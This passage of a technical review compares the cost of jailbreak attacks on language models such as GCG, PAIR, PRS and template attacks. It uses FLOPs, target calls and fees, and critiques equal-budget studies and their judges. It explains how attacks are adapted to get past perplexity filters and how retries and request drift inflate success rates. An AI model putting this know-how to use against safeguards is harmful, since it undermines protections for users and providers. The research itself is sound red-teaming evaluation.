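That ratio comes from training, but GCG changes only the prompt, so it can skip the half of the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) lists the two halves separately, as $2NL$ for the gradients that flow back through the model and $2N_tL$ for the $N_t$ parameters being trained. With $N_t = 0$, a backward pass takes no more compute than a forward pass. Counting GCG's backward pass as two forward passes therefore overstates its total compute, though only slightly, as the next calculation shows.

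### What one step costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the rule to three attacks. Let $N_M$, $N_A$ and $N_J$ be the parameter counts of the target, the attacker model and the judge. Let $L_{\text{gen}}$ be the length of the target's reply, $L_A$ the text the attacker model reads and writes, $L_J$ the text the judge reads, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ the request plus GCG's suffix. One step then costs

$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J,$$

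$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A,$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J.$$

The 128 is the number of candidates GCG scores in each step. The 3 accounts for the gradient, with 2 for the backward pass (counted as twice a forward pass) and 1 for ranking the possible token changes. Using 2 or 4 instead would change the compute per step by less than 1%. The formulas count the target's compute only for its reply, so reading a long template adds nothing to the total.

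The table shows each part for a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each and an attacker model with 7 billion. The lengths are 250 tokens for the reply, 2,000 for the judge and 100 for GCG's sequence, all within the ranges Ehghaghi and colleagues report. They give no average for the attacker model, so the 600 tokens used here is an assumption.

| TFLOPs per step | Template | PAIR | GCG |
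|---|---|---|---|
| Target's reply | 4.0 (11%) | 4.0 (9%) | 4.0 (2%) |
| Judge | 32.0 (89%) | 32.0 (72%) | 32.0 (13%) |
| Attacker model | – | 8.4 (19%) | – |
| Scoring candidates | – | – | 204.8 (83%) |
| Gradient | – | – | 4.8 (2%) |
| Total | 36.0 | 44.4 | 245.6 |

Computing the gradient is the only part of GCG that requires white-box access, and it takes about 2% of the compute. GCG uses so much compute because it checks many candidates, which a search without gradients would also have to do. GCG's high compute per step is therefore not an argument against gradients themselves.

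The judge uses far more compute than any other part of the template attack or PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues run it after every step of every attack and stop an attack when the judge classifies it as successful. Boreiko and colleagues count a judge's compute only where the attack itself uses one. Whether the judge is counted affects the comparison more than any choice about the backward pass. A GCG step takes about 7 times as much compute as a template step with the judge included, and about 53 times as much without it.

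These shares are only approximate. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the template attack reached a 50% success rate on a model with 0.5 billion parameters using an average of 8.2 TFLOPs, a quarter of the compute that one 2,000-token judge call would use. The judge probably processed much less text than the paper states, which would make its actual share smaller.

### A worked example: GCG and PAIR on Vicuna

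JailbreakBench reports both queries and tokens for its attacks on Vicuna-13B. GCG used 7,500 times as many queries as PAIR but only 1,400 times as many tokens, because a GCG query averages 66 tokens and a PAIR query about 350.

At $2 \times 13$ billion FLOPs per token, GCG's 17 million tokens take $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. Its 500 gradient computations add about 0.6%. PAIR's 12,000 tokens take $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, but that counts only the target's input and output. PAIR's attacker model also processes long instructions with worked examples and a conversation that grows with each round. If an average attacker call involves 2,000 tokens and Mixtral's 13 billion active parameters, the 34 calls take $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, nearly six times the target's total. A judge with 7 billion parameters that processes 600 tokens per call adds $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs.

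| Cost per request | GCG | PAIR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 256,000 | 34 | 7,500 |
| Tokens of the target | 17 million | 12,000 | 1,400 |
| FLOPs of the target | $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 1,400 |
| FLOPs of all models | $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 190 |

The last row depends on the assumed lengths and on the judge. One with 70 billion parameters would lower the ratio to about 90.

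We can also check the figures against measured running time. In the PAIR paper, a GCG run of the same size on Vicuna took 1.8 hours on an A100, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. At that speed the search would take 24 minutes, so the processor ran at about 22% of its peak. If an A100 rents for two dollars an hour, the run cost $3.60, which is 120 times the three-cent cost of a successful PAIR attack in the same paper.

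PAIR needs far fewer resources than GCG in every one of these units, and no plausible change to the assumptions would reverse that. Whether the advantage is 7,500-fold or 100-fold still matters, because an attacker could close a hundredfold gap by running GCG with fewer steps and candidates, perhaps without losing much of its success rate.

### Three meanings of "matched"

Once the unit is settled, researchers can still match attacks in different ways. They can fix the cost and compare success rates, which is what most people mean by a matched budget. They can also fix a success rate $\tau$ and ask how much each attack must spend to reach it:

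$$C_{\tau} = \min\{c : \text{ASR}(c) \ge \tau\}.$$

If an attack never reaches $\tau$, its cost counts as infinite. Ehghaghi and colleagues set $\tau$ at 50%. Measuring cost can reveal differences that success rates miss. For example, Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to get past two filters that block improbable text, one based on simple word statistics and one on a language model's own probabilities. PRS succeeded on 62% of requests against each filter, but the median cost was $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs against the statistical filter and $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs against the language-model filter.

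A more complete approach is to plot success against cost over the whole range. Ehghaghi and colleagues call the result a risk-compute curve. Another study, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fits such curves with a saturating exponential, which climbs quickly and then levels off.

Two invented attacks show how these measures can give different results. Attack A starts fast and then stalls, while attack B starts slowly and keeps improving. Costs are in arbitrary units, and straight lines connect the points.

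| Cost | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of A | 0% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Success of B | 0% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

A's success rate is 30 points higher than B's at a budget of 10 and 30 points lower at 100, and the curves cross at 40. A reaches 50% success at a budget of 10 and B at 34, so a study with that threshold would report that B needs more than three times the budget. With a threshold of 80%, B needs 75 units and A never reaches it. Averaging each curve doesn't settle which attack is better, because the average depends on where the plot ends. Up to a budget of 100, B averages 59% and A 54.5%. Up to 50, A averages 49% and B 38%.

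Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize their curves with a similar average, called average efficiency. They define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of compute, which would be a plain success rate. But they report it per TFLOP, and the numbers look as if they divided by compute twice. Whatever the exact calculation, an attack whose curve ends at a low amount of compute gets a high score.

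Matching attacks on their limit also differs from matching them on their average use. He and colleagues give each attack the same maximum number of calls per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the average budget used per request, which early successes lower. An attack with a limit of 100 calls that succeeds on the first call for half the requests, and fails on the rest, averages 50.5 calls. A plot of averages would place it beside an attack that uses about 50 calls on every request, even though lowering its limit from 100 calls to 50 would leave its success rate at 50%.

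### Preparation, reuse, stopping and caching

All of these measures assume that all the work behind an attack is counted, but much of it can happen outside the experiment. Boreiko and colleagues give the extreme example of a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks, which would count as using zero FLOPs. They add that PRS and AutoDAN have a milder form of the same problem, because both start from prepared material. Chao and colleagues give no query or token counts for the human-written template and the transferred suffixes in JailbreakBench, because it is unclear how to count them.

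If preparation costs $S$ and the attacker uses the result on $m$ requests, each of which costs a further $c$, the full cost per request is

$$\frac{S}{m} + c.$$

For PRS on Vicuna, JailbreakBench counts 3,000 tokens per request, or about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. If finding the starting suffix took one full search of 10,000 iterations, at 800 tokens each (the average length of a PRS query in the benchmark's Llama-2 results), that search alone would use $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, about half as many as a GCG run. Spread over the benchmark's 100 requests, it would add $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs to each, and PRS would use about as much compute as PAIR. The advantage of PRS over PAIR in the published figures could come entirely from leaving out the search for the starting suffix.

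By the same formula, GCG can use less compute than PAIR if one suffix is reused across many requests. If a suffix worked on every request, the $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs used to find it would match PAIR's total after about 190 requests, and GCG would use less compute from then on. Most suffixes optimized for a single request won't work that widely. A universal suffix optimized on 25 requests at once could take up to 25 times as much compute to find, in which case it would match PAIR's total after about 4,600 requests.

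The ranking depends on $m$, and no experiment can measure $m$ on its own. Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made templates and suffixes have limited value because developers will probably patch newer models against them. A patch keeps $m$ small. Attackers who share their prompts increase it, at least until the developer notices.

Human work is even harder to include. He et al. acknowledge that target calls don't capture the effort of writing templates, and FLOPs don't capture it either. A dollar figure could in principle. At $50 an hour, an hour of a specialist's time costs as much as 14 of the GCG runs priced above. A template that took a week to write would then be among the most expensive attacks in the comparison, unless its cost were spread over many users.

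Stopping rules also affect the cost. In JailbreakBench, GCG runs all 500 steps on every request, whereas PAIR stops at its first success. On a weakly defended model such as Vicuna, GCG may find a working suffix long before step 500, so part of the 190-fold gap may come from the stopping rule rather than the attack. Boreiko and colleagues use a different stopping rule for each attack. GCG stops when its loss falls below 0.05, PAIR when its judge's score reaches 5, PRS when the agreeing first word becomes more than 99% likely, and AutoDAN after 20 steps without improvement. The attacks' curves therefore end at different costs, and a short curve may only mean that the attack's rule stopped it early.

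All of GCG's candidates in a run share the text before the suffix, so a program can process that text once and cache the result for reuse. Caching saves the most computation when the system prompt is long. JailbreakBench reports 17 million tokens for GCG on each of Llama-2 and Vicuna, or 66 tokens per candidate, but Llama-2's system prompt alone has well over 100, so the count evidently excludes it. The system prompt adds little computation if it is cached, but without caching, GCG's computation on Llama-2 would be roughly three times what the token count suggests. PAIR benefits from caching too, since its attacker model receives the same instructions in every call.

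### FLOPs or target calls

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure attacks in FLOPs, much as cryptographers use a work factor, the computation needed to break a system. A FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware, and it puts gradients, attacker models and judges on one scale. They also argue that FLOPs can be converted to energy, time or money by multiplying by a conversion factor, so attacks rank the same by any of these measures.

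Ranking attacks by FLOPs also ranks them by practical cost if a FLOP costs the same in every attack, but it often doesn't. GCG scores its candidates in large batches, which keep a processor busy. PAIR's models generate one token at a time, which usually leaves much of the processor idle. An attacker who rents those models also pays the provider's retail price. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect limits on memory, latency and parallel work. A twofold difference in FLOPs is therefore weak evidence of which attack is cheaper in practice, but a hundredfold difference is probably enough to tell.

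He and colleagues object that counting FLOPs treats different resources as interchangeable. They use target calls instead because every black-box attack needs them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them through quotas, warnings and account suspensions. An attacker can rent more computers to run an attacker model, but can't as easily get the provider to allow more target calls. He and colleagues report attacker calls separately and look for attacks that do well on both measures. None of the attacker-model methods they tested was best on both at every success level.

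For closed models, FLOPs are also hard to count because $N$ is secret. $N$ cancels out when comparing two attacks that run only the target, but not when attacks also use other models. For example, one attack might need 10 target calls and 30 calls to an attacker model with 70 billion parameters, while another needs 40 target calls and no attacker model. If all calls are equally long, the first attack takes fewer FLOPs when the target uses more than 70 billion parameters per token, and more FLOPs when it uses fewer parameters. Outsiders often can't tell whether the target is above or below that threshold.

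Treating calls as the scarce resource assumes that providers notice repeated attempts and act on them. Menon and Cheng (2026) make the same assumption in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, and say that how well particular detection methods work has yet to be evaluated. Calls also probably don't all carry the same risk, since a request in scrambled letters presumably stands out more than one of PAIR's readable prompts.

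Neither target calls nor FLOPs suit every comparison. Target calls make sense for attacks on a commercial service, where the provider can cut the attacker off. On open models, an attacker can generate as many replies as the hardware allows, so computation is the limit. Judging whether GCG's gradients are worth using requires FLOPs, or a cost derived from them, because GCG's search needs no target calls.

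Menon and Cheng published a compromise in October 2026, a success rate that subtracts a penalty for extra steps. Each request scores

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\ S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K_i$ is the number of steps after the first, and $N$ is here an upper limit on steps. They set $c$ at 0.2 and average the scores over all requests.

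Menon and Cheng's results show a flaw in how they apply the penalty. It lowered PAIR's success rate by exactly 20% on all three models they tested, and GCG's by only 15% to 16%, although PAIR had a limit of 20 steps and GCG had 250. They must have used each attack's own limit as $N$, because with a shared limit of 250, PAIR's 20 steps would have lowered its success rate by only about a tenth of one percent. The penalty thus measures how much of its own limit an attack used, and raising that limit can reduce the penalty. For GCG, $K_i$ is the step at which the best suffix appeared, even though the search runs to the end and a provider would see none of it. The penalty is also mild, since a success never scores below 0.8. An attack that succeeds on 50% of requests using all its steps still scores higher than one that succeeds on 39% at the first attempt.

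## Equal-compute experiments in which attacker models and templates lead

Three studies from 2026 compared gradient-based and black-box attacks under equal budgets, measured in FLOPs in two studies and in iterations in the third. In all three, attacks that reword the request or wrap it in a template did better than attacks that optimize a suffix.

### Ten steps on nine models

In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and a template attack on nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tried transferred GCG suffixes on a tenth model. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and repeated everything on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. They averaged each result over ten random seeds.

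Each attack stopped when the judge (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) labeled a reply unsafe, or after ten steps. The template attack used eight versions of the request, one of which had no wrapper. PAIR used Qwen2.5-7B as its attacker. Unlike the original, it followed a single chain of ten prompts instead of 30 short conversations, and the attacker received only the latest prompt, reply and verdict.

GCG needed about 400 TFLOPs to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba, while PAIR needed 39 and the templates needed 23. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 73% of requests, PAIR on 97% and the templates on 94%.

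The JailbreakBench results follow the same pattern. The table gives the TFLOPs each attack needed to reach 50%, with its success rate after ten steps in brackets. Tulu3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released versions from several stages of training.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 (98%) | 18 (99%) | 8.5 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 482 (67%) | 48 (94%) | 23 (93%) |
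| Qwen3-4B | never (28%) | 38 (96%) | 24 (83%) |
| Tulu3-8B, base model | 60 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu3-8B, fine-tuned on example answers | never (34%) | never (40%) | 52 (51%) |

On all nine models, the templates reached a 50% success rate with the least compute, while GCG either needed the most or never reached 50%. GCG fell short on Qwen3-4B and the fine-tuned Tulu3, both of which have some safety training. It also had the lowest final success rate on eight of the nine models, with a three-way tie on the Tulu3 base model.

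Attacker models had no clear lead over templates in the study. After ten steps, PAIR led on three target models, the templates led on four, and they tied on two. Several of these gaps were a single point. The templates used less compute throughout.

Random variation between runs doesn't explain GCG's deficit. Most of the final success rates have 95% intervals of ±4 percentage points or less. These intervals come from repeated runs on the same requests, so they don't measure how much the results would change with different requests. Repeating the experiment on JailbreakBench partly tests this, and for each attack, the target models ranked almost identically on the two benchmarks. However, the benchmarks share some requests, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same judge, attack settings and ten-step limit on both. A flaw in any of those would affect both sets of results.

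### Ten steps are the start of GCG's curve

The ten-step limit restricts GCG far more than the other attacks. Ten steps of 128 candidates are only 0.5% of the 256,000 in GCG's default run. The share may be even lower, because the first step tests the starting prompt before the attack has changed it, which leaves nine updates and 1,152 candidates. Each update changes one token, so at most nine of the suffix's 20 tokens can differ from the exclamation marks GCG starts with. In the example that Ehghaghi and colleagues print, several updates changed a token that an earlier update had already changed.

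GCG normally keeps improving for much longer. When Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix against four models, the loss fell steeply for the first half of a 500-step run, then flattened. Ehghaghi and colleagues themselves cite *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) as evidence that more compute predictably improves attacks.

Many of PAIR's and TAP's successes come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, and the gains had fallen sharply by the third. PAIR's successes against Claude Opus 4.8 came mostly in the first two rounds. Ten steps may still cut PAIR short on some targets. The averages He and colleagues report for runs of up to 100 calls imply that a successful PAIR attack on Llama-3.1-8B took about ten calls on average. A ten-step limit therefore covers a large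 part of PAIR's curve but almost none of GCG's.

GCG does better against PAIR when it runs for longer. Menon and Cheng gave GCG 250 steps and PAIR 20 rounds on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. GCG succeeded on 54% with Vicuna-7B and 46% with Mistral-7B, compared with 17% and 31% for PAIR. PAIR led only on Zephyr-7B, by 60% to 53%, and a single persuasive rewrite of each request did about as well there as PAIR. This comparison favors GCG, since its 250 steps use far more compute than PAIR's 20 rounds. But it suggests that GCG's 67% or 73% on Qwen2.5-7B may not be the most that gradients can achieve.

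A longer run could change the results more on some targets than on others. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR had already succeeded on 97% of the HarmBench requests, so GCG could do little more than match it. On the fine-tuned Tulu3, all three attacks finished between 34% and 51%, so any of them might have led with a hundred times the compute.

The final success rates also give a comparison at equal numbers of target calls, because every step of every attack includes one reply from the target. GCG lost this comparison despite using several times as much compute per call. But a white-box attacker has no reason to call the target for a reply at every step, because GCG can search without those replies.

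### Reported costs smaller than one step

Some of the compute figures in the table are too small to be averages per request. Every request goes through at least one step, so the average can't be lower than the compute for one step. But on the Tulu3 base model, the reported figures for reaching 50% are 9, 11 and 60 TFLOPs, about a quarter of the earlier estimates for one step.

The paper's appendices don't explain how Ehghaghi and colleagues computed the point where a curve crosses 50%, and their published algorithm records only the step at which an attack first succeeds. The appendices do give the judge's instructions and show that the program cuts the prompt to 1,000 characters and the reply to 1,500 before passing them to the judge. At about four characters per token, the judge's input is at most around 900 tokens, not the 2,000 assumed earlier. GCG's sequence may also be shorter than 100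 tokens, since a short request and a 20-token suffix total about 50 tokens.

These corrections roughly halve the compute per step. The remaining factor of two would appear if Ehghaghi and colleagues drew a straight line from zero to the first measured point. The base model has no safety training and probably complies with nearly every request at the first step, so the line would rise from 0% to almost 100% over one step's compute and cross 50% about halfway along.

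| TFLOPs, Tulu3-8B base model | Template | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, lengths assumed earlier | 36 | 44 | 246 |
| One step, shorter texts | 18 | 27 | 123 |
| Half of a shorter step | 9 | 13 | 62 |
| Reported cost of reaching 50% | 9 | 11 | 60 |

The match is close enough that this is probably the explanation, though the lengths are estimates and other combinations could give similar totals. An attacker can't run half a step, so the smallest compute figures result from how the curve is drawn. This doesn't change the order of the attacks, because it shrinks all three figures by about the same factor. The effect is small when an attack needs several steps to reach 50%, as GCG does on Qwen2.5-7B.

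The results on the base model are also weak evidence about the attacks, because the model may have answered before any attack took place. In the paper's examples, PAIR and the template attack start with the plain request, and GCG starts with the plain request followed by exclamation marks. If the base model answered that first prompt, GCG's sixfold higher compute use there went to a search it didn't need. The same is probably true of many requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, where all three attacks ended with success rates of 98% or more.

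### What the judge compared

A more serious problem is that the judge can label a reply unsafe after the attacker has turned the request into a harmless one. In the paper's example of a successful PAIR attack, the original request is for a way to download pirated files without getting caught. The attacker rewrites it repeatedly, and the tenth prompt is about how to set up a torrent program for open-source software. The target replies with an ordinary setup guide, which the judge labels unsafe, although it helps with the original request no more than the program's manual would.

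This could happen because the judge never receives the original request. Its instructions have a slot for the request, but the program fills the slot with whatever prompt was just sent to the target. If PAIR changes the subject completely, the judge decides only whether the reply looks unsafe as an answer to the new prompt. GCG leaves the request in place, and the templates still contain it, so neither attack can benefit from drifting away from it.

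One printed example can't show how common such mistakes are, but rescoring the saved replies against the original requests could. If a quarter of PAIR's successes on Qwen2.5-7B were such mistakes, its 97% success rate on HarmBench would fall to 73%, level with GCG. PAIR's lead over GCG is therefore less certain than the templates' lead, which these mistakes don't affect.

Templates have a different advantage, which is that a ten-step attack has eight different prompts and retries some of them. In the printed example, a template failed at the second step and succeeded when the program used it again at the tenth. The target evidently chooses its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and work later. Retrying prompts is a legitimate way to attack a model, but it accounts for part of the templates' success.

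### Efficiency per TFLOP

Ehghaghi and colleagues also report average efficiency, their measure of success per TFLOP, by which Qwen2.5-7B is 18 times as vulnerable to the templates as to GCG on HarmBench. The final success rates, 94% for the templates and 73% for GCG, differ by a factor of only 1.3, so most of the 18-fold gap must come from the compute each GCG step uses and from how early the templates succeed.

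The measure is useful for an attacker with a small budget who wants as many successes as possible, but it is of little use to one who has enough compute to cover the whole curve and wants a particular request answered. On the fine-tuned Tulu3, PAIR is seven times as efficient as GCG on the HarmBench requests, yet neither attack's success rate exceeded 50%. PAIR's efficiency would not help an attacker who needed an answer that PAIR couldn't obtain in ten steps.

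### Fitted curves for four kinds of attack

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran reached a similar result with a wider range of attacks in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (March 2026). They treat every attack as an optimization with limited compute and plot its success against FLOPs. They compare four families of attack: optimization-based methods, prompting methods in which a model refines its own attempts, sampling many attempts and selecting among them, and genetic algorithms. They tested several model families and sizes on a varied set of harmful goals.

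To summarize each attack, they fit a saturating exponential to its results. Such a curve usually has the form

$$S(c) = S_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-c/c_0}\right),$$

where $c$ is the compute used, $S_{\max}$ is the level at which success stops rising, and $c_0$ sets how fast it gets there. At $c = c_0$ an attack has reached 63% of its ceiling.

Wang and colleagues find that prompting methods tend to be the most compute-efficient, ahead of optimization-based ones, and that they combine high success with prompts that are hard to detect. This supports the weak version of the claim about access, that black-box attacks give more success for the same compute, but it doesn't show which attack can reach the highest success rate when compute isn't limited.

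Fitting a curve to a slow attack such as GCG gives a meaningful ceiling only if the runs are long. Well below $c_0$, the curve is almost a straight line with slope $S_{\max}/c_0$, so the data determine only that ratio. At a budget of 10, an attack with a ceiling of 100% and $c_0 = 200$ has a success rate of 4.9%, while one with a ceiling of 50% and $c_0 = 100$ has a success rate of 4.8%. No ordinary experiment could tell these apart, yet at a budget of 500 the rates are 92% and 50%. A ceiling fitted to ten steps of GCG on a resistant model would therefore be mostly guesswork.

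Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why prompting leads. They describe rewriting a prompt as an optimization step and compare the two kinds of update from the same state. They conclude that prompt-based attacks optimize more effectively in the space of prompts. Using a shared starting point is a good idea because it removes any head start that one attack gained from its earlier steps or opening prompt.

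One GCG update changes a single token, whereas an attacker model can replace every word at once, so we would expect the attacker model to improve more per update even if gradients are informative. GCG might still do better after many updates. Like the comparison of PAIR with GCG, this one also doesn't separate the value of gradients from the value of readable text. An attacker could in principle combine the two by using gradients to choose between readable rewrites.

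### Five hundred iterations for every attack

The third study is much smaller, and it matched iterations instead of compute. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, tested three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 18 requests from HarmBench. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that is also designed to increase the target's attention to the suffix. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of human-written templates and uses a language model to mutate them. PAPILLON starts with an empty pool, uses a language model to write and mutate templates, and tailors each template to one request.

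Each attack had a budget of 500 iterations per request, and Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. The table shows the reported totals for time, target calls and money, each divided by 18. The last column covers only fees for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the mutations for the two black-box attacks and served as a judge inside PAPILLON.

| Attack | Successes out of 18 | Time per request | Target calls per request | Fees per request |
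|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | 1 | 21 minutes | not reported | none |
| GPTFuzzer | 15 | 10 minutes | 500 | 3 cents |
| PAPILLON | 4 | 19 minutes | 367 | 15 cents |

Martignago and colleagues warn that one more success or failure could change the ranking. This applies to PAPILLON and AttnGCG, since two equally good methods would show a gap of 4 to 1 or more about 17% of the time by chance. The warning is too cautious about GPTFuzzer, because if it and AttnGCG were equally good, the chance of a split of 15 to 1 or more in its favor would be about two in a million.

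The work in one iteration differs between attacks. An AttnGCG iteration uses a gradient and a batch of candidates, with no reply from the target. A PAPILLON iteration uses one new template and one reply. GPTFuzzer tries one new template on all 18 requests in each iteration, so its 500 iterations were the total for the experiment, not for each request. PAPILLON's fees were nearly six times as high as GPTFuzzer's because it paid for a new mutation with every target call, while GPTFuzzer paid for one mutation per 18 calls.

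By a rough calculation, AttnGCG used 8 to 40 times as much compute as GPTFuzzer, though it took only twice as long. If AttnGCG scored GCG's usual 512 candidates per step, at 50 tokens each, it used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs per request. GPTFuzzer's 500 target calls would take about $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs if each involved 600 tokens. Its mutations ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed, but even with the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, they would add only about $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs.

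The scoring was also unequal, and it favored GPTFuzzer. For AttnGCG, Martignago and colleagues judged one reply per request, produced with the final suffix. For GPTFuzzer, they counted a success if any of up to 500 replies passed both its own judge and Llama Guard. An attack whose prompts each work 0.5% of the time, independently of one another, would succeed on 92% of requests under GPTFuzzer's rule but only 0.5% under AttnGCG's. Judging the best suffix from each of AttnGCG's 500 steps would have been fairer and might have raised its score.

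PAPILLON's result suggests that GPTFuzzer's strength came from its human-written templates. Both attacks used the same model to write mutations, but GPTFuzzer started with the templates and succeeded on 15 requests, while PAPILLON started without any and succeeded on 4. Martignago and colleagues think the original templates may already work on Llama-3.1 without much mutation. They didn't test the templates unchanged, so it's unclear how much the language model added. PAPILLON's score may also be low because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to rewrite a request, which wasted part of the budget.

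AttnGCG already used the most compute, so matching compute would have hurt it further, while matching the number of judged replies would have helped it by an unknown amount.

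## Equal-compute experiments in which token search leads

Boreiko and colleagues had already reported nearly the opposite result at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They recorded the FLOPs of every attack. The two attacks that search for a suffix token by token, PRS and GCG, had the highest average success rates, and PAIR came fourth of five. PRS ranked first without using gradients, so the result is evidence for token search but not for white-box access.

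### Five attacks on ten models

Boreiko and colleagues used 300 requests from HarmBench, excluding those for copyrighted text. They attacked ten open chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, six from Meta's Llama family. Every model received Llama-2's safety system prompt and could write up to 512 tokens. HarmBench's judge scored the replies.

The comparison included BEAST as well as PRS, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. BEAST extends the request one token at a time, drawing each new token from the target's next-token probabilities and keeping the 15 most promising versions. It therefore needs access to log-probabilities but not gradients.

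Each attack ran first without restrictions and then in a version adapted to a limit on unnatural text. The table gives both success rates in percent, with the adapted version's rate second.

| Target | PRS | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82, 63 | 36, 24 | 1, 0 | 4, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97, 96 | 10, 7 | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Gemma-7B | 46, 45 | 14, 14 | 15, 15 | 9, 8 | 0, 1 |
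| Vicuna-13B | 98, 95 | 70, 60 | 67, 55 | 19, 17 | 32, 32 |
| Mean of all ten | 89, 82 | 28, 24 | 22, 19 | 13, 13 | 10, 10 |

PRS came first on all ten models. GCG beat PAIR on nine, both before and after adaptation. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where each succeeded on at most 2% of requests without the limit. Some of GCG's leads are small enough to be due to chance, such as 32% to 27% on Gemma-2-2B, but those on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna are not.

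PAIR and GCG would both have averaged higher with fewer Llama models among the targets, but GCG would still have led. PAIR averaged 5% on the six Llama models and 27% on the other four, while GCG averaged 18% and 44%.

PRS did worst on Gemma-7B. Boreiko and colleagues found that PRS quickly made the agreeing first word likely, but the model often refused right after it. This happened only with the safety system prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who gave Gemma-7B no system prompt, reached 100% success with PRS on a different set of requests. GCG has a similar weakness. Menon and Cheng point out that the suffix with the lowest loss may still fail to produce a jailbreak.

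The system prompt is probably not why GCG scored 3% on Llama-2-7B in JailbreakBench, although the two early benchmarks on their own seem to point to it. Boreiko and colleagues used the same system prompt as JailbreakBench and got 36%, close to HarmBench's 34.5%. They took the requests, judge, reply length and GCG code from HarmBench, so one of those four probably explains the difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues blame the judge, which they describe as much stricter than the one in the original GCG paper.

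### The limit on unnatural text

The usual objection to attacks with nonsensical suffixes is that a filter can block improbable text. When the attacks were not adapted to it, Boreiko and colleagues' filter cut the success rate of PRS to 0% on every model and that of GCG to 3% or less, while PAIR's barely fell. But an attacker who knows about the filter would search only among suffixes that pass it, so the researchers rebuilt all five attacks to do that.

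The filter estimates how probable each token is given the one before it, using counts of adjacent token pairs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. In every eight-token stretch of the prompt, the geometric mean of these probabilities must be higher than 1 in 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The adapted GCG shortlists only tokens that pass. The adapted PRS draws its changes from the 100,000 most common pairs, and the adapted PAIR uses its attacker model to generate another prompt when one fails the filter.

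PRS lost an average of 7 points and GCG lost 4, but the attacks' ranking stayed the same. PAIR's readable prompts therefore gave it no advantage once every attack had to pass the same filter.

The limit is loose, though. The adapted PRS suffixes are still jumbles of words, only slightly more probable than the filter requires. When Boreiko and colleagues made the filter so strict that it blocked 5% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed 25% attack success on Llama-2-7B. That is still far above the 2% PAIR reached under the looser limit.

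### How equal the budgets were

Boreiko and colleagues measured each attack's compute and plotted success against it, but they let each attack keep its own limit and stopping rule instead of giving all the attacks equal budgets. The last column of this table gives the estimated compute of a full run against Llama-2-7B. The estimates use the text lengths from the JailbreakBench calculations above and count only the parameters that Mixtral uses for each token.

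| Attack | Limit per request | FLOPs of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20 conversations of 3 rounds | $4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| GCG | 500 steps of 512 candidates | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| PRS | 100,000 steps | $1 \times 10^{18}$ |

PRS could thus use about 250 times as much compute as PAIR, although it usually stopped much earlier. On the first 50 requests, it succeeded 90% of the time against Llama-2-7B and used a median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, equivalent to about 3,200 PRS steps or eight full runs of PAIR.

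Would PAIR have caught up with eight times the budget? PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests with Llama-2-7B. If every request were equally hard and each further run had the same chance, eight runs would succeed on

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^8 \approx 28\%$$

of them. The true figure would be lower, because some requests are harder than others and extra runs mostly repeat the same failures. With its own budget capped at the median, PRS would have succeeded on 40% to 50%. Its lead over PAIR on this model therefore survives at equal compute, provided its preparation counts as free.

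GCG's lead over PAIR is less certain. A full GCG run uses as much compute as about 50 PAIR runs, and for that many runs the same formula gives PAIR a success rate of up to 88%, compared with GCG's 36%. PAIR would probably fall well short of 88%, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it would beat GCG with equal compute.

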